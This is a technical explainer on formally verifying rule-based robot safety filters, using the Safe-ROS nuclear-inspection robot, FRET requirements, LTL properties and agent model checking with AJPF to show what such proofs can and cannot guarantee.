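# Formal verification of rule-based safety filters in robots by agent model checking and deductive proof

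## What a rule-based safety filter is and what can be verified about it

A rule-based safety filter is a small program that checks the commands proposed by a robot's main controller, such as "drive forward at half a metre per second". The controller may be a path planner, a navigation package or a learned model. The filter uses explicit, human-written rules to decide whether to pass each command to the motors, block it or replace it with a safe one. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in their review *The Safety Filter*, use the term more broadly for any automatic process that monitors an autonomous system as it runs and alters its intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure. Their review includes methods that solve an optimisation problem at every step and methods that rely on learned functions. A rule-based filter is much simpler and may consist of a single rule that stops the robot when an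 obstacle comes too close.

That plainness makes formal verification feasible. Formal verification uses mathematical or logical methods to establish that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing only samples cases. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed its use on robots in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and argued that testing and simulation alone give too little evidence to certify an autonomous robot. Most of the software on such a robot is hard to verify formally. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) note in *Safe-ROS* that path planning and image processing rely on approximation and probability, and that sensor data vary too much for a fully deterministic model. They therefore leave the main controller of their nuclear-inspection robot unverified and verify a filter that can override it.

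In symbols, let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, u the command that the main controller proposes, and S(x) the set of commands that are safe in state x. A filter is a function φ such that

- φ(x, u) = u, if u belongs to S(x);
- φ(x, u) is some member of S(x), if u does not.

This simplifies what Hsu and colleagues call a perfect safety filter, for which S(x) contains exactly the commands that keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Real filters approximate S(x) with something easier to compute, such as a distance threshold. The requirement to let safe commands through also matters, because a robot that never moves will not drive into anything but is useless.

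### Where the arrangement comes from

The pattern comes partly from factory automation. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, were worried about plants that kept outdated control software because an error in a new version could halt production. Their Simplex architecture lets engineers install new software on a running system, while a trusted safety controller keeps operation safe if the application code is faulty. To demonstrate it, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software and insert any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

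Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow Bubble Sort that has been proved correct and a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the system uses Bubble Sort instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

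Commands to a machine are harder to check than sorted lists, because often no test can show whether a command is the right one. Sha therefore judges commands by their consequences. The system rejects a command that might lead to an unstable state and accepts any other without proof that it is right. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one derived from the 747. The sophisticated controller should control the aircraft only in states from which the simpler one could take over.

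Aviation researchers now use the term runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe its Simplex form as a monitor that watches the aircraft and the main controller's output, a backup controller that computes a safe command, and decision logic that selects which command goes through. They open with a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

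The main controller in that case was a human, and the system did not need a model of how that person would behave. Hobbs and colleagues observe that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. They also record how the designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. One pilot expected colleagues to switch the system off after a single false activation, which helps explain why avoiding interference ranked above preventing collisions. The standard ASTM F3269 describes a runtime assurance architecture for unmanned aircraft.

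Process-plant engineers developed something similar in hardware. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes a safety instrumented system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, together with final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. Each task the system performs, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure passes a limit, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the process-industry standard IEC 61511, gives requirements for these systems from specification to maintenance. Benjumea and colleagues call their filter a SIF, borrowing the term from process plants.

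### A deterministic filter in an unpredictable world

"Deterministic" here means only that the filter draws no random numbers and makes the same decision whenever it has the same beliefs and internal state.

Nothing follows about what the inputs will be. Hsu and colleagues write the motion of a robot and its surroundings as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where k counts time steps and d is a disturbance that stands for everything the model cannot predict, such as wind, a worn motor or plain modelling error. A deterministic φ fixes how the filter answers x and u. It has no hold on d. A colleague may move a barrel while the robot is driving, or a laser beam may miss a thin cable. Whoever verifies the filter must therefore show that it responds properly to every sequence of inputs that could arrive, including the improbable ones.

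This limits what one can prove. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give the example of a satellite that must keep to a path. They cannot prove that it always believes it is on the path, because a broken fuel line may vent and knock it off. They can prove that once its control program believes it is off the path, the program forms the intention to return. They generally verify the choices a program makes based on its beliefs and leave the effects of those choices to other methods. A program verified this way never picks an option it believes is dangerous, but it may still pick a dangerous one if its beliefs are wrong.

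Any stronger claim about the physical robot requires assumptions about its sensors, brakes and surroundings. Hsu and colleagues accept this. In their view, a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures, and critics who read it as a promise of absolute safety misunderstand it.

A rule in the filter seldom needs exact sensor values. Fisher and colleagues note that the decision-making part of such a system usually depends on whether some quantity has reached a threshold, which other software can reduce to a yes or a no. With n of these inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations at any moment, so a stop rule with one input has two. If the filter reasoned about raw sensor data instead, the unpredictability would be unmanageable, because a single laser scan contains many distances and each can take a vast number of values.

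### The working vocabulary, with small examples

**ROS nodes and topics.** The Robot Operating System (ROS) is middleware that lets separately written programs on a robot exchange data. Each program is called a node. A node publishes messages to a named channel, called a topic, and every node subscribed to that topic receives them. The ROS Index entry for *safety_limiter*, updated in April 2026, describes a publicly downloadable safety filter. This node subscribes to a topic of velocity commands and limits the vehicle's speed when a linear prediction of its motion shows a collision.

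A **BDI agent** is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes that it has money but no food, it adopts a plan to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. Anyone who reads the program can see why the agent went to the shop. Beliefs often begin as percepts, which are symbolic facts that other code derives from sensor data and passes to the agent. Gwendolen, a BDI language designed with verification in mind, runs an agent in a cycle of taking in percepts and messages, selecting an intention and a plan, and carrying out the next step.

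**Linear temporal logic** (LTL) describes whole runs of a system. G p means that p holds at every moment of the run, and F p means that p holds now or at some later moment. For a lift, G ¬(moving ∧ door_open) means that the lift never moves with its door open, and G (called → F arrived) means that every call eventually leads to an arrival. F sets no deadline, so a lift that arrives a year after the call still satisfies the second formula.

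**Model checking.** A model checker explores every run a system can make and checks whether each one satisfies such a formula. The lift example has two yes-or-no variables, moving and door_open, and so at most four states. The checker starts with the lift at rest and the door shut, follows every transition the control program allows, and looks for a run that reaches the forbidden state. If a passenger can press "open" between floors and the program obeys, the checker returns that sequence of events as a counterexample.

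Agent model checking applies model checking to a BDI program. The tool for Gwendolen, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), executes the agent program directly, so no separate abstract model is needed. A verification environment replaces the sensors and the world and supplies percepts at random. Fisher and colleagues explain that whenever AJPF reaches a random choice, it explores both outcomes.

In **deductive verification**, a tool reasons about the program instead of visiting its states one by one. For example, a function might return v when v is at most 10 and return 10 otherwise. The result never exceeds 10, because the function returns v only if v is at most 10 and returns 10 if v is greater. These two cases cover infinitely many integers. A contract states what a piece of code may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee in return. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer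 writes contracts next to the code, and an automatic prover tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

### Safe-ROS as built

Benjumea and colleagues built their system around the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheel-drive robot with a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances by laser. Their use case is routine inspection at a British nuclear site, but so far the robot has driven only in simulation and in a university laboratory.

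The main controller is the standard navigation stack of ROS Noetic. One node flattens the LiDAR's three-dimensional point cloud into a two-dimensional scan and publishes it on the topic /scan. Other nodes use the scan to estimate the robot's motion and its position on a stored map. The move_base node then plans a path to the next inspection point and publishes velocity commands on /cmd_vel. Sensor noise or an error in the estimated position can cause move_base to plan an unsafe motion, so the robot needs a filter.

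The filter starts from the same /scan topic. A Java program, running outside ROS and connected to it by a software bridge, reads each scan and picks out the smallest distance. If this is below 0.05, five centimetres in the metres that ROS uses, the program adds the percept too_close to the beliefs of a Gwendolen agent. This is the whole agent:

```
GWENDOLEN
:name: agilex_agent

:Plans:
+too_close: {True} <-
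    stop_moving,
    +stopped;
```

The first line names the language, and the second names the agent. The agent has no initial beliefs or goals, so it has nothing to do until a percept arrives. The :Plans: section contains one plan.

Its trigger is +too_close. The plus sign marks a new belief, so the plan starts when the agent comes to believe that an obstacle is too close. The braces after the colon hold the guard, a further condition on the agent's beliefs. Here the guard is True, so the plan applies whatever else the agent believes. The arrow separates the trigger and guard from the plan's steps.

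The step stop_moving is an action. The agent hands it to the Java program, which publishes the value true on a topic named /gwendolen_control. In the last step, +stopped, the agent adds to its own beliefs that the robot has stopped. It does this as soon as it has issued the action, without any reading from the wheels, so "stopped" means only that a stop request has gone out.

The plan is triggered when the belief too_close is added, so something has to remove that belief once the obstacle is gone. Otherwise, on the usual semantics, a later obstacle would produce no new event to trigger the plan. The Java code printed in the paper adds the percept but does not remove it, so a reader who wanted to rely on repeated stops would have to look for the removal in the full code.

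The request goes to the override node, a small Python program called cmd_vel_interceptor, placed between move_base and the motors. It subscribes to /cmd_vel and to /gwendolen_control. It normally forwards each velocity command unchanged, but after receiving true from the agent's side, it publishes a zero-velocity command instead. According to Benjumea and colleagues, normal forwarding resumes when no new stop signals arrive. Hobbs and colleagues call this behaviour unlatched. A latched system keeps the backup command in force until a separate release condition holds. Unlatched filters interrupt the mission less, but they return control to the same planner that brought the robot to the obstacle.

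The parts correspond to those in older patterns. In plant terms, the LiDAR is the sensor, the Java program and the agent are the logic, and the override node is the final element. In Simplex terms, the backup controller only outputs a constant zero velocity.

The prototype departs from both traditions on independence. Benjumea and colleagues say that in a final deployment the filter and the main controller should be independent, diverse and segregated, ideally with different processors and redundant sensors, but in their proof of concept both run on the same hardware and share the LiDAR. Some diversity remains, because the agent runs in a Java framework while the navigation software is in Python and C++. But a fault in the LiDAR, or in the node that flattens its data, would blind both the planner and the filter. One of the properties Sha requires of this kind of architecture is protection,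 meaning that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component. This is harder to argue for when both run on the same computer.

The authors concede that a hardware cut-off could enforce a rule this simple. They chose a BDI agent with more complex behaviour in mind, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which a cut-off cannot do. The present program is best read as a trial of the method on the smallest rule that could be useful.

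### From hazard to standstill

The stop rule prevents a collision only if every step from sensing to stopping works, and each step needs its own kind of evidence. When an obstacle comes near, the sensor must detect it and the Java program must turn the reading into a percept. The agent must then decide to stop and send a message, the override node must act on that message, the motors must respond, and the robot must stop before it touches the obstacle.

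| Link | What happens in Safe-ROS | Checks that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An obstacle comes within five centimetres | Hazard analysis, which is a matter of human judgement |
| Sensor | The LiDAR measures it and the distance appears on /scan | Testing; a runtime monitor for missing or implausible readings |
| Percept | Java code compares the smallest distance with 0.05 and adds too_close | Deductive verification of the comparison; testing |
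| Decision | The agent's plan selects stop_moving | Agent model checking |
| Message | The value true travels over the bridge to /gwendolen_control | Model checking of a communication model; a runtime monitor for lost or late messages |
| Override | cmd_vel_interceptor replaces the command with zero velocity | Deductive verification |
| Motor | The drive electronics carry out the zero command | Testing; a runtime monitor that compares command and motion |
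| Standstill | The robot comes to rest before contact | Deductive proof from equations of motion, with assumed limits on speed, delay and braking |

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a property while the robot runs. It can detect a failure but cannot rule one out beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues mention two simple kinds. One checks that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal, and the other checks that incoming data lie within a reasonable range. Tests can exercise the whole chain, but only for the cases that somebody thought to try.

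Fisher and colleagues draw the same division between percept and decision when they separate the question of whether a system chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. Agent model checking addresses the first question. The verification environment replaces everything above the decision in the table, so the result does not depend on the LiDAR.

Benjumea and colleagues model checked the agent's decision and proved a Dafny model of the override. They state that their guarantees do not cover perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators. The message that carries the decision to the override is therefore unverified. If the bridge drops it, the robot keeps moving while the agent believes it has stopped, because the override node still forwards commands, as its contract requires.

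## Turning a hazard into a property that a tool can check

Every check on a filter starts from a sentence in ordinary English, usually taken from a hazard analysis. Analysts go through a machine's task or design piece by piece and ask what could go wrong. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, SHARD, that analysts applied to a robot that helps people dress. SHARD prompts analysts with five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value), and each answer suggests a requirement. For an inspection robot's stop command, omission means that no command comes when a barrel is near, and commission means that the robot stops without reason. An early command stops it too far away to inspect anything, a late one arrives after contact, and a wrong value slows the robot when it should stop.

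Benjumea and colleagues took one requirement from an earlier hazard analysis of the inspection robot's job, that "the robot shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles." A tool can't check this as written, because it doesn't give a number for "safe distance" or specify what the robot should do as the gap closes. They turned it into rule R1, which says that when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately.

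R1 is narrower than the requirement it came from. It sets a fixed distance of 5 cm and specifies stopping as the response. It also covers only obstacles that the robot detects, so a robot that runs over an undetected cable violates the original requirement but not R1. Whether 5 cm leaves enough room to brake has to be calculated from the equations of motion.

### FRET and its structured English

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the rule in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which NASA's Ames Research Center develops as open-source software. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues write in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* that natural language is too ambiguous for a tool to analyse and that most engineers find logical notation unintuitive. Their compromise is FRETish, a restricted English that FRET translates into temporal logic. A FRETish sentence has up to seven fields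 in a fixed order.

| Field | What the writer states | If the writer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes or part of the run in which the requirement applies | It applies throughout |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | No trigger is needed |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Not allowed |
| Shall | The keyword that marks a requirement | Not allowed |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | The response must simply hold |
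| Timing | When the response must hold | "Eventually" |
| Response | What the component must make true | Not allowed |

A requirement that reads well can still mean something its writer did not intend. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) gives the example of an autopilot that should keep its altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. The first attempt at the requirement is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". In FRETish, "if" refers to the moment the condition becomes true and "always" means from then on, so the autopilot would have to hold its altitude forever, even after the pilot switched the function off. The second attempt moves the condition into the response, so that the autopilot must always satisfy "if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude". A third limits this to cruising mode. FRET helps writers catch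 such mistakes with diagrams and a simulator, in which they edit a timeline of signals and see where the requirement holds.

FRETish has eight kinds of scope, an optional condition, and ten timings, which give 160 combinations, each with its own formula template. An error in a template would affect every requirement that used it. Giannakopoulou and colleagues therefore built a checker that generates example runs, works out from the definition of FRETish whether a requirement should hold on each, and compares the result with the formula's value. FRET produces a future-time and a past-time version of every formula. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how the past-time version can be passed to a tool that generates runtime monitors, which can use only data from the run so far.

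### How "immediately" became "eventually"

In FRETish, Benjumea and colleagues' rule reads:

```
(global) whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped
```

FRET translates it into

G (too_close → F stopped),

which means that at every moment of the run, if too_close holds, then stopped holds at that moment or later. The five centimetres have disappeared into the name too_close, so the formula is only as good as the Java comparison behind that name. The subject has changed from the robot to the agent. And "immediately" has become "eventually".

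Benjumea and colleagues explain that their model checker, AJPF, supports neither explicit time nor the temporal logic operator X ("next"), where X p means that p holds at the next moment. They therefore used FRET's default timing, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

The missing operator is only part of the difficulty. FRET has the keyword "immediately", but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that it puts the response at the same logical timepoint as the trigger and does not guarantee anything about delays in the physical robot. For a "whenever" rule, this gives G (too_close → stopped), which does not use X. The agent would still violate this formula because it records stopped only at the end of its plan, so for a few steps it believes too_close but not stopped.

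What an engineer wants lies in between:

G (too_close → F[0,k] stopped),

where the stop must come within k timepoints. AJPF's property language cannot express this. Even with X added, k would count steps of the program and not milliseconds. As future work, Benjumea and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's code and checking real-time properties on it, as earlier researchers did for vehicle platoons.

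### Safety and liveness

Changing one word moved the rule from one class of property to another. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its door open. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it may still happen however long the run has gone without it.

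G (too_close → F stopped) is a liveness property, although it comes from what engineers call a safety requirement. Suppose the robot detects a barrel and drives on for an hour. The log of that hour does not refute the formula, because the robot might still stop later. If "stopped" described the wheels, a robot that hit the barrel and stopped against it would also satisfy the formula.

The requirement that stopped must eventually hold after too_close can be violated only by an infinite run, so tests and runtime monitors, which cover only finite runs, cannot catch a violation. A model checker can, because an infinite run in a model with finitely many states must return to some state. The checker looks for a loop that the system can enter after too_close without stopped ever holding. If it finds none, the agent cannot ignore an obstacle for ever, but it may still respond too late. Requiring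 a stop within k timepoints gives a safety property, because the violation is complete once k timepoints have passed without a stop.

### What the robot does and what the agent believes

Benjumea and colleagues made one more change before they ran the checker. In AJPF's notation, where [] means always and <> means eventually, the property became

```
[] (B(agilex_agent, too_close) -> <> B(agilex_agent, stopped))
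```

B stands for "believes". The formula means that if the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. It covers only the agent's beliefs, not how close the obstacle actually is or whether the wheels have stopped.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue for stating the properties to be proved in terms of the agent's beliefs. They replace the traditional goal G ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with G B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). Similarly, F good (something good eventually happens) becomes F B good (the agent eventually believes that something good is happening).

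Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove claims about an agent's beliefs rather than about the world, mainly because proofs about the world rest on hidden assumptions. Such proofs need a model of the world, and any reasonably accurate model contains many abstractions that the people relying on the result may never see and that even the modellers may lose track of. A claim about beliefs needs no such model, because the checker tries every combination of percepts and the result holds whatever the world does. An engineer who knows more, such as how a sensor behaves, can add that knowledge as an explicit premise and derive a stronger conclusion. Dennis and colleagues also observe that in many of these systems the agent replaces a human operator while the control system underneath is already trusted. The main concern is then whether the agent would decide as the operator would have with the same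 information.

The argument is sound for decisions, but much depends on which beliefs the formula mentions. Strictly, G B ¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues describe it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is the weaker formula G ¬B bad. An agent with no beliefs, such as one whose LiDAR has failed, satisfies the weaker formula. The Safe-ROS agent follows this weaker pattern. It intervenes only if it believes too_close, so a failed sensor has the same effect as an empty floor. A rule that let the robot move only while the agent believed path_clear would stop the robot when the sensor failed.

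A different problem is that nothing in the agent's one-plan program removes the belief "stopped." If the belief persists, the formula is true for every obstacle after the first, whatever the agent does.

### The properties a filter needs

Even a filter with a single rule needs more than one formula. In the table below, `hazard` means that the filter believes the hazard is present, `in` is the main controller's command, and `out` is the command that reaches the motors. `held` is true while a stop is in force, and `reset` is the condition for lifting it. The operator `R` is pronounced "release", and `p R q` means that `q` holds up to and including the first moment when `p` holds, or forever if `p` never holds.

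| Property | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | G ((hazard ∨ held) → out = 0) | While the filter believes there is a hazard, or a stop is in force, the motors receive only zero commands |
| Response | G (hazard → F stop_request) | Whenever the filter believes there is a hazard, it sooner or later requests a stop |
| Transparency | G ((¬hazard ∧ ¬held) → out = in) | With no hazard and no stop in force, commands pass unchanged |
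| Release | G (held → (reset R held)) | A stop stays in force until the reset condition holds |
| Compatibility | G ¬(must_stop ∧ must_move) | The rules never require the robot to stop and to move at the same moment |

Response is the only liveness property here, and it becomes a safety property if F has a bound. It cannot replace blocking. A filter can satisfy the response formula by requesting one stop, then cause a collision by forwarding commands again while the barrel is still in front of the robot. Designs like Safe-ROS have this risk because the override is unlatched and the plan runs only when the belief arrives.

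Transparency guards against the opposite failure, in which a filter sends the motors only zero commands even when there is no hazard and no stop in force. Such a filter can satisfy every other row. Transparency does not catch a filter that imposes a stop at power-up and never lifts it, because the formula applies only when no stop is in force. A further property, G (reset → F ¬held), would require the filter to eventually lift a stop once the reset condition holds.

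If the reset condition is merely "the obstacle is no longer within 5 cm", a noisy sensor that alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 cm will make the robot start and stop repeatedly. Requiring a larger distance to restart than to stop would prevent this, as would requiring a human acknowledgement.

When a filter consists of two programs, its output cannot change at the same moment as a belief, so engineers split the blocking property into two parts. One part links the hazard to the stop request that passes between the programs, and the other links that request to the zero command. Benjumea and colleagues verified a response property for the agent. For a model of the override, they verified blocking and transparency, with the stop request in place of the hazard. They state no release property, and compatibility does not arise because they have only one rule.

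### When two rules clash

Suppose the inspection robot acquires a second rule, to leave any area where radiation is high. A simple formalisation of the pair would be:

```
whenever too_close robot shall immediately satisfy speed = 0
whenever radiation_high robot shall immediately satisfy speed > 0
```

Each rule is reasonable, and a robot can easily follow either one alone. With two yes-or-no inputs there are four cases.

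| too_close | radiation_high | Speeds that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | any |
| yes | no | zero |
| no | yes | any above zero |
| yes | yes | none |

The tool must check whether the robot can follow both rules at every possible radiation level, because the robot does not choose the level. A search for just one run on which both rules hold would succeed, for example by finding a run where the radiation stays low. Pressburger calls a set of requirements realizable if a system exists that satisfies them for every valid input from the environment. His autopilot example has the same kind of conflict as the radiation case, with two requirements whose conditions can hold at once. One sends the system from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control, and the other sends it from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and its sensor data are good.

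The engineer first declares each variable as either an input, which the system monitors, or an output, which it controls. Declaring radiation_high as an output by mistake can hide the conflict, because the tool can then satisfy the rules by keeping the radiation low. The checker then searches for a conflict, which *FCP* (2026) defines as a finite sequence of inputs that meets all assumptions about the inputs but for which every possible sequence of outputs breaks some requirement. For the two rules above, one step with both inputs true is enough. The method in *FCP* also returns a minimal set of conflicting requirements, which helps the engineer find the problem when there are a hundred rules instead of two.

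*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) treats realizability as a game in which the environment picks inputs and the system picks outputs. The requirements are realizable if the system has a winning strategy. Weakening "immediately" to "eventually" has another drawback in this game. If both rules said "eventually", the system could win by alternately stopping and moving for as long as the obstacle and the radiation lasted. The checker would report no conflict, even though the robot would jerk towards the obstacle in a radiation field.

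The engineers, rather than a tool, have to decide how to repair the clash. They could give one rule priority, for example by adding "and not too_close" to the radiation rule. They could specify direction instead of speed, so that the robot may back away from the obstacle. Or they could assume that the two conditions never occur together, which lets the check pass but leaves the robot without a defined response if they do. Giving priority to stopping may also be wrong, since Benjumea and colleagues warn that a robot that stops near a hazard may not be in a safe state.

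An unnoticed conflict between requirements can also undermine later proofs, because anything follows from contradictory premises. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports a class exercise in which student groups formalised the requirements for the parts of a microwave oven and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole. Every group succeeded, but many did so only because they had specified the parts incorrectly. One group had written two requirements that could not both hold when the oven was cooking with its keypad enabled. Testing may well miss such conflicts. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) checked rule sets for several robots and other systems and found conflicts that arose only in very limited circumstances.

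### 146 requirements for a dressing robot

Chakraborty and colleagues show how this works with a long list of rules for a robot that helps people dress. The robot identifies and prepares a garment, approaches the user, guides the user's arms in and completes the task. Hazards arise throughout, from the user's behaviour, poor sensing, the garment's condition, the workspace, the signals between person and robot, and contact forces. An earlier study had derived 146 requirements in ordinary English from three analyses: one of human error at particular stages of dressing, one of human error at any stage, and the SHARD analysis of the robot. Two researchers rewrote these requirements in FRETish over ten weeks. An expert on the dressing task and an expert on FRET checked every result, and clarifying the ambiguous requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert.

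The researchers ended with 117 distinct requirements. Some of the original requirements contained several obligations. For example, they split the one for a user who obstructs the robot's path into three: pause and remind the user to keep still, alert a user who leaves the robot's operating range, and make an emergency stop if a collision threatens. The first was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing. The researchers counted such duplicates once but kept both records, so they could still trace each hazard to a rule.

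Of the 117 rules, 44 use the timing "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70%. A typical "before" rule forbids the robot from treating dressing as complete until it has dressed the user correctly, and FRET translates it with the release operator. Only three rules use "eventually", and another four have no stated timing and default to "eventually". Ten set a limit with "within", which AJPF could not express. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast this distribution with the four case studies in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), where "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint" were the most common. They do not claim that their distribution is typical of robots that work with people.

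Vague words caused the most visible trouble. "Timely" became five ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the dressing expert's laboratory experience. FRET requires a number but cannot check whether it is the right one.

The language itself caused other difficulties. Several requirements called a variable valid, accurate, correct or safe, and the expert explained that a correct value must also be valid and accurate. FRET cannot record such dependencies. It also does not let a requirement refer to another that it contains, so the researchers had to repeat edits by hand. The requirement that the robot listen for the user's speech while it is talking had the same formula as the requirement that it stop talking when the user speaks, and this formula left out the duty to listen. *FRETting about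 Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, also reports that the language lacks "for all" and "there exists". The Safe-ROS rule can do without them only because the Java code reduces all the distances in a scan to the smallest one.

The realizability check found two real conflicts. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use several communication channels before confirming, one when the spoken command was incomplete and the other when background noise was too loud. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a revised rule but do not report whether it removed the conflicts. The check does not account for probabilities, and it timed out on some groups of requirements.

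The problem it found most often was that the requirements did not define the robot's state well enough at the first moment of a run. Even a filter with one rule needs a defined starting state. In Benjumea and colleagues' model of the override, no stop is in force at the start, so the override would forward commands before the agent had read a scan.

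## Checking the filter's decisions by agent model checking

How much a passed AJPF check proves depends on the details of the program, the environment and the formula, so it helps to follow one check step by step.

### How a Gwendolen agent runs

Fisher and colleagues' *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a Gwendolen agent as a set of beliefs and a set of intentions. Each intention is a stack of deeds associated with an event, such as gaining a new belief. A deed can add or remove a belief, set up a goal or perform an action, and the agent carries out one deed in each reasoning cycle. Every change in its beliefs creates an event. If the intention it selects has no deeds yet, the agent fills the stack from a plan whose trigger matches the event and whose guard is true.

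The Safe-ROS agent therefore carries out stop_moving in the same cycle that it comes to believe too_close, and adds the belief stopped in the next cycle.

The agent tests a guard only when it selects a plan, so the plan continues even if its guard later becomes false. An agent with several intentions may also alternate between them, one deed at a time. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), the handbook for Gwendolen and AJPF, describes a lock that programmers can use to prevent this alternation. Neither feature matters for an agent with one short plan, but together they can make a filter with two rules fail.

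### The program as its own model

AJPF runs the agent program itself, so there is no separate model that could differ from the code. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine. PathFinder can save the complete state of a program, return to it later and continue in a different way. The Gwendolen interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF can use PathFinder to run the interpreter, which in turn runs the agent. Dennis and colleagues note that checking a program directly is usually much slower than checking a model of it.

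Model checking verifies only the agent. PathFinder handles only Java, so the engineer has to write the verification environment in Java too. In Safe-ROS, this environment replaces the code that compares the smallest distance with 0.05, so the model checker would not find an error in that code.

A run branches wherever the program draws a random value or the scheduler chooses which of several agents goes next. Runs of a filter with one agent branch only at the random draws, and there is one yes-or-no draw for each percept.

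By default, AJPF records a new state each time the agent advances its reasoning cycle. An engineer can switch this off to reduce the number of states, and AJPF then records them only at choices. Dennis warns that AJPF can then miss short-lived situations, such as an intention that the agent forms and carries out before the next check of the property.

### What the property language can express

AJPF's formulas combine statements about the agent with temporal operators, which include `U` (until) and `R` (release) as well as `[]` and `<>`.

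| Written as | True when | Example for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| `B(ag, f)` | Agent `ag` believes `f` | It believes an obstacle is too close |
| `G(ag, f)` | The agent has the goal `f` | It has the goal of reaching the door |
| `I(ag, f)` | The agent has the intention `f` | It is pursuing the goal of reaching the door |
| `ItD(ag, f)` | The agent intends to carry out action `f` | A stop is on one of its stacks |
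| `D(ag, f)` | The last action that changed the environment was `f`, by this agent | It has issued a stop and nothing since |
| `P(f)` | `f` is a percept that holds in the environment | The environment is supplying too_close |

Negation, written `~`, can only appear directly before one of these statements, so "never both" must be written as "always either not the one or not the other". The language has no "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what should count as the next step of an agent program.

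`D` needs care because it describes the agent's latest action, even if that action is long past. If the agent issues a stop and then does nothing for an hour, `D(ag, stop_moving)` stays true for that hour. A correct agent would violate a formula that forbids it to believe `too_close` while `D(ag, drive)` is true, because an obstacle can appear just after the agent issues a drive command.

### How the search finds a bad run

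AJPF looks for a run that violates the property. It negates the formula and turns the result into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the run passes through a marked state infinitely often. The negation of G (too_close → F stopped) is

F (too_close ∧ G ¬stopped),

which means that at some moment the agent believes too_close and from then on never believes stopped. An automaton for this formula needs two states.

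- **Waiting.** The automaton can stay here for as long as it likes. At any moment when the agent believes too_close and not stopped, it may move to Caught.
- **Caught**, the marked state. The automaton can stay here only while the agent does not believe stopped. If that belief arrives, this attempt to find a violation fails.

AJPF then explores pairs of a program state and an automaton state. It follows one run forward until the program has nothing left to do or it reaches a pair it has already visited. It then backs up to the most recent choice with an untried outcome and takes that outcome. If it finds a loop of pairs that stays in Caught, it has found a run on which the agent believes too_close and never afterwards believes stopped. If it runs out of choices first, it prints "no errors detected".

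Dennis prints the log of a small search of this kind, in which one agent puts down a block and another puts down a flag. AJPF moves from state 0 to state 5 and then to state 6, which it has already visited. It backs up to state 5, tries the other outcome, finds nothing new, and backs up to state 4, where an untried choice leads to a new state, state 8. If a formula only requires something to happen eventually, AJPF abandons a branch once it has happened, since nothing later on the branch could make the formula false.

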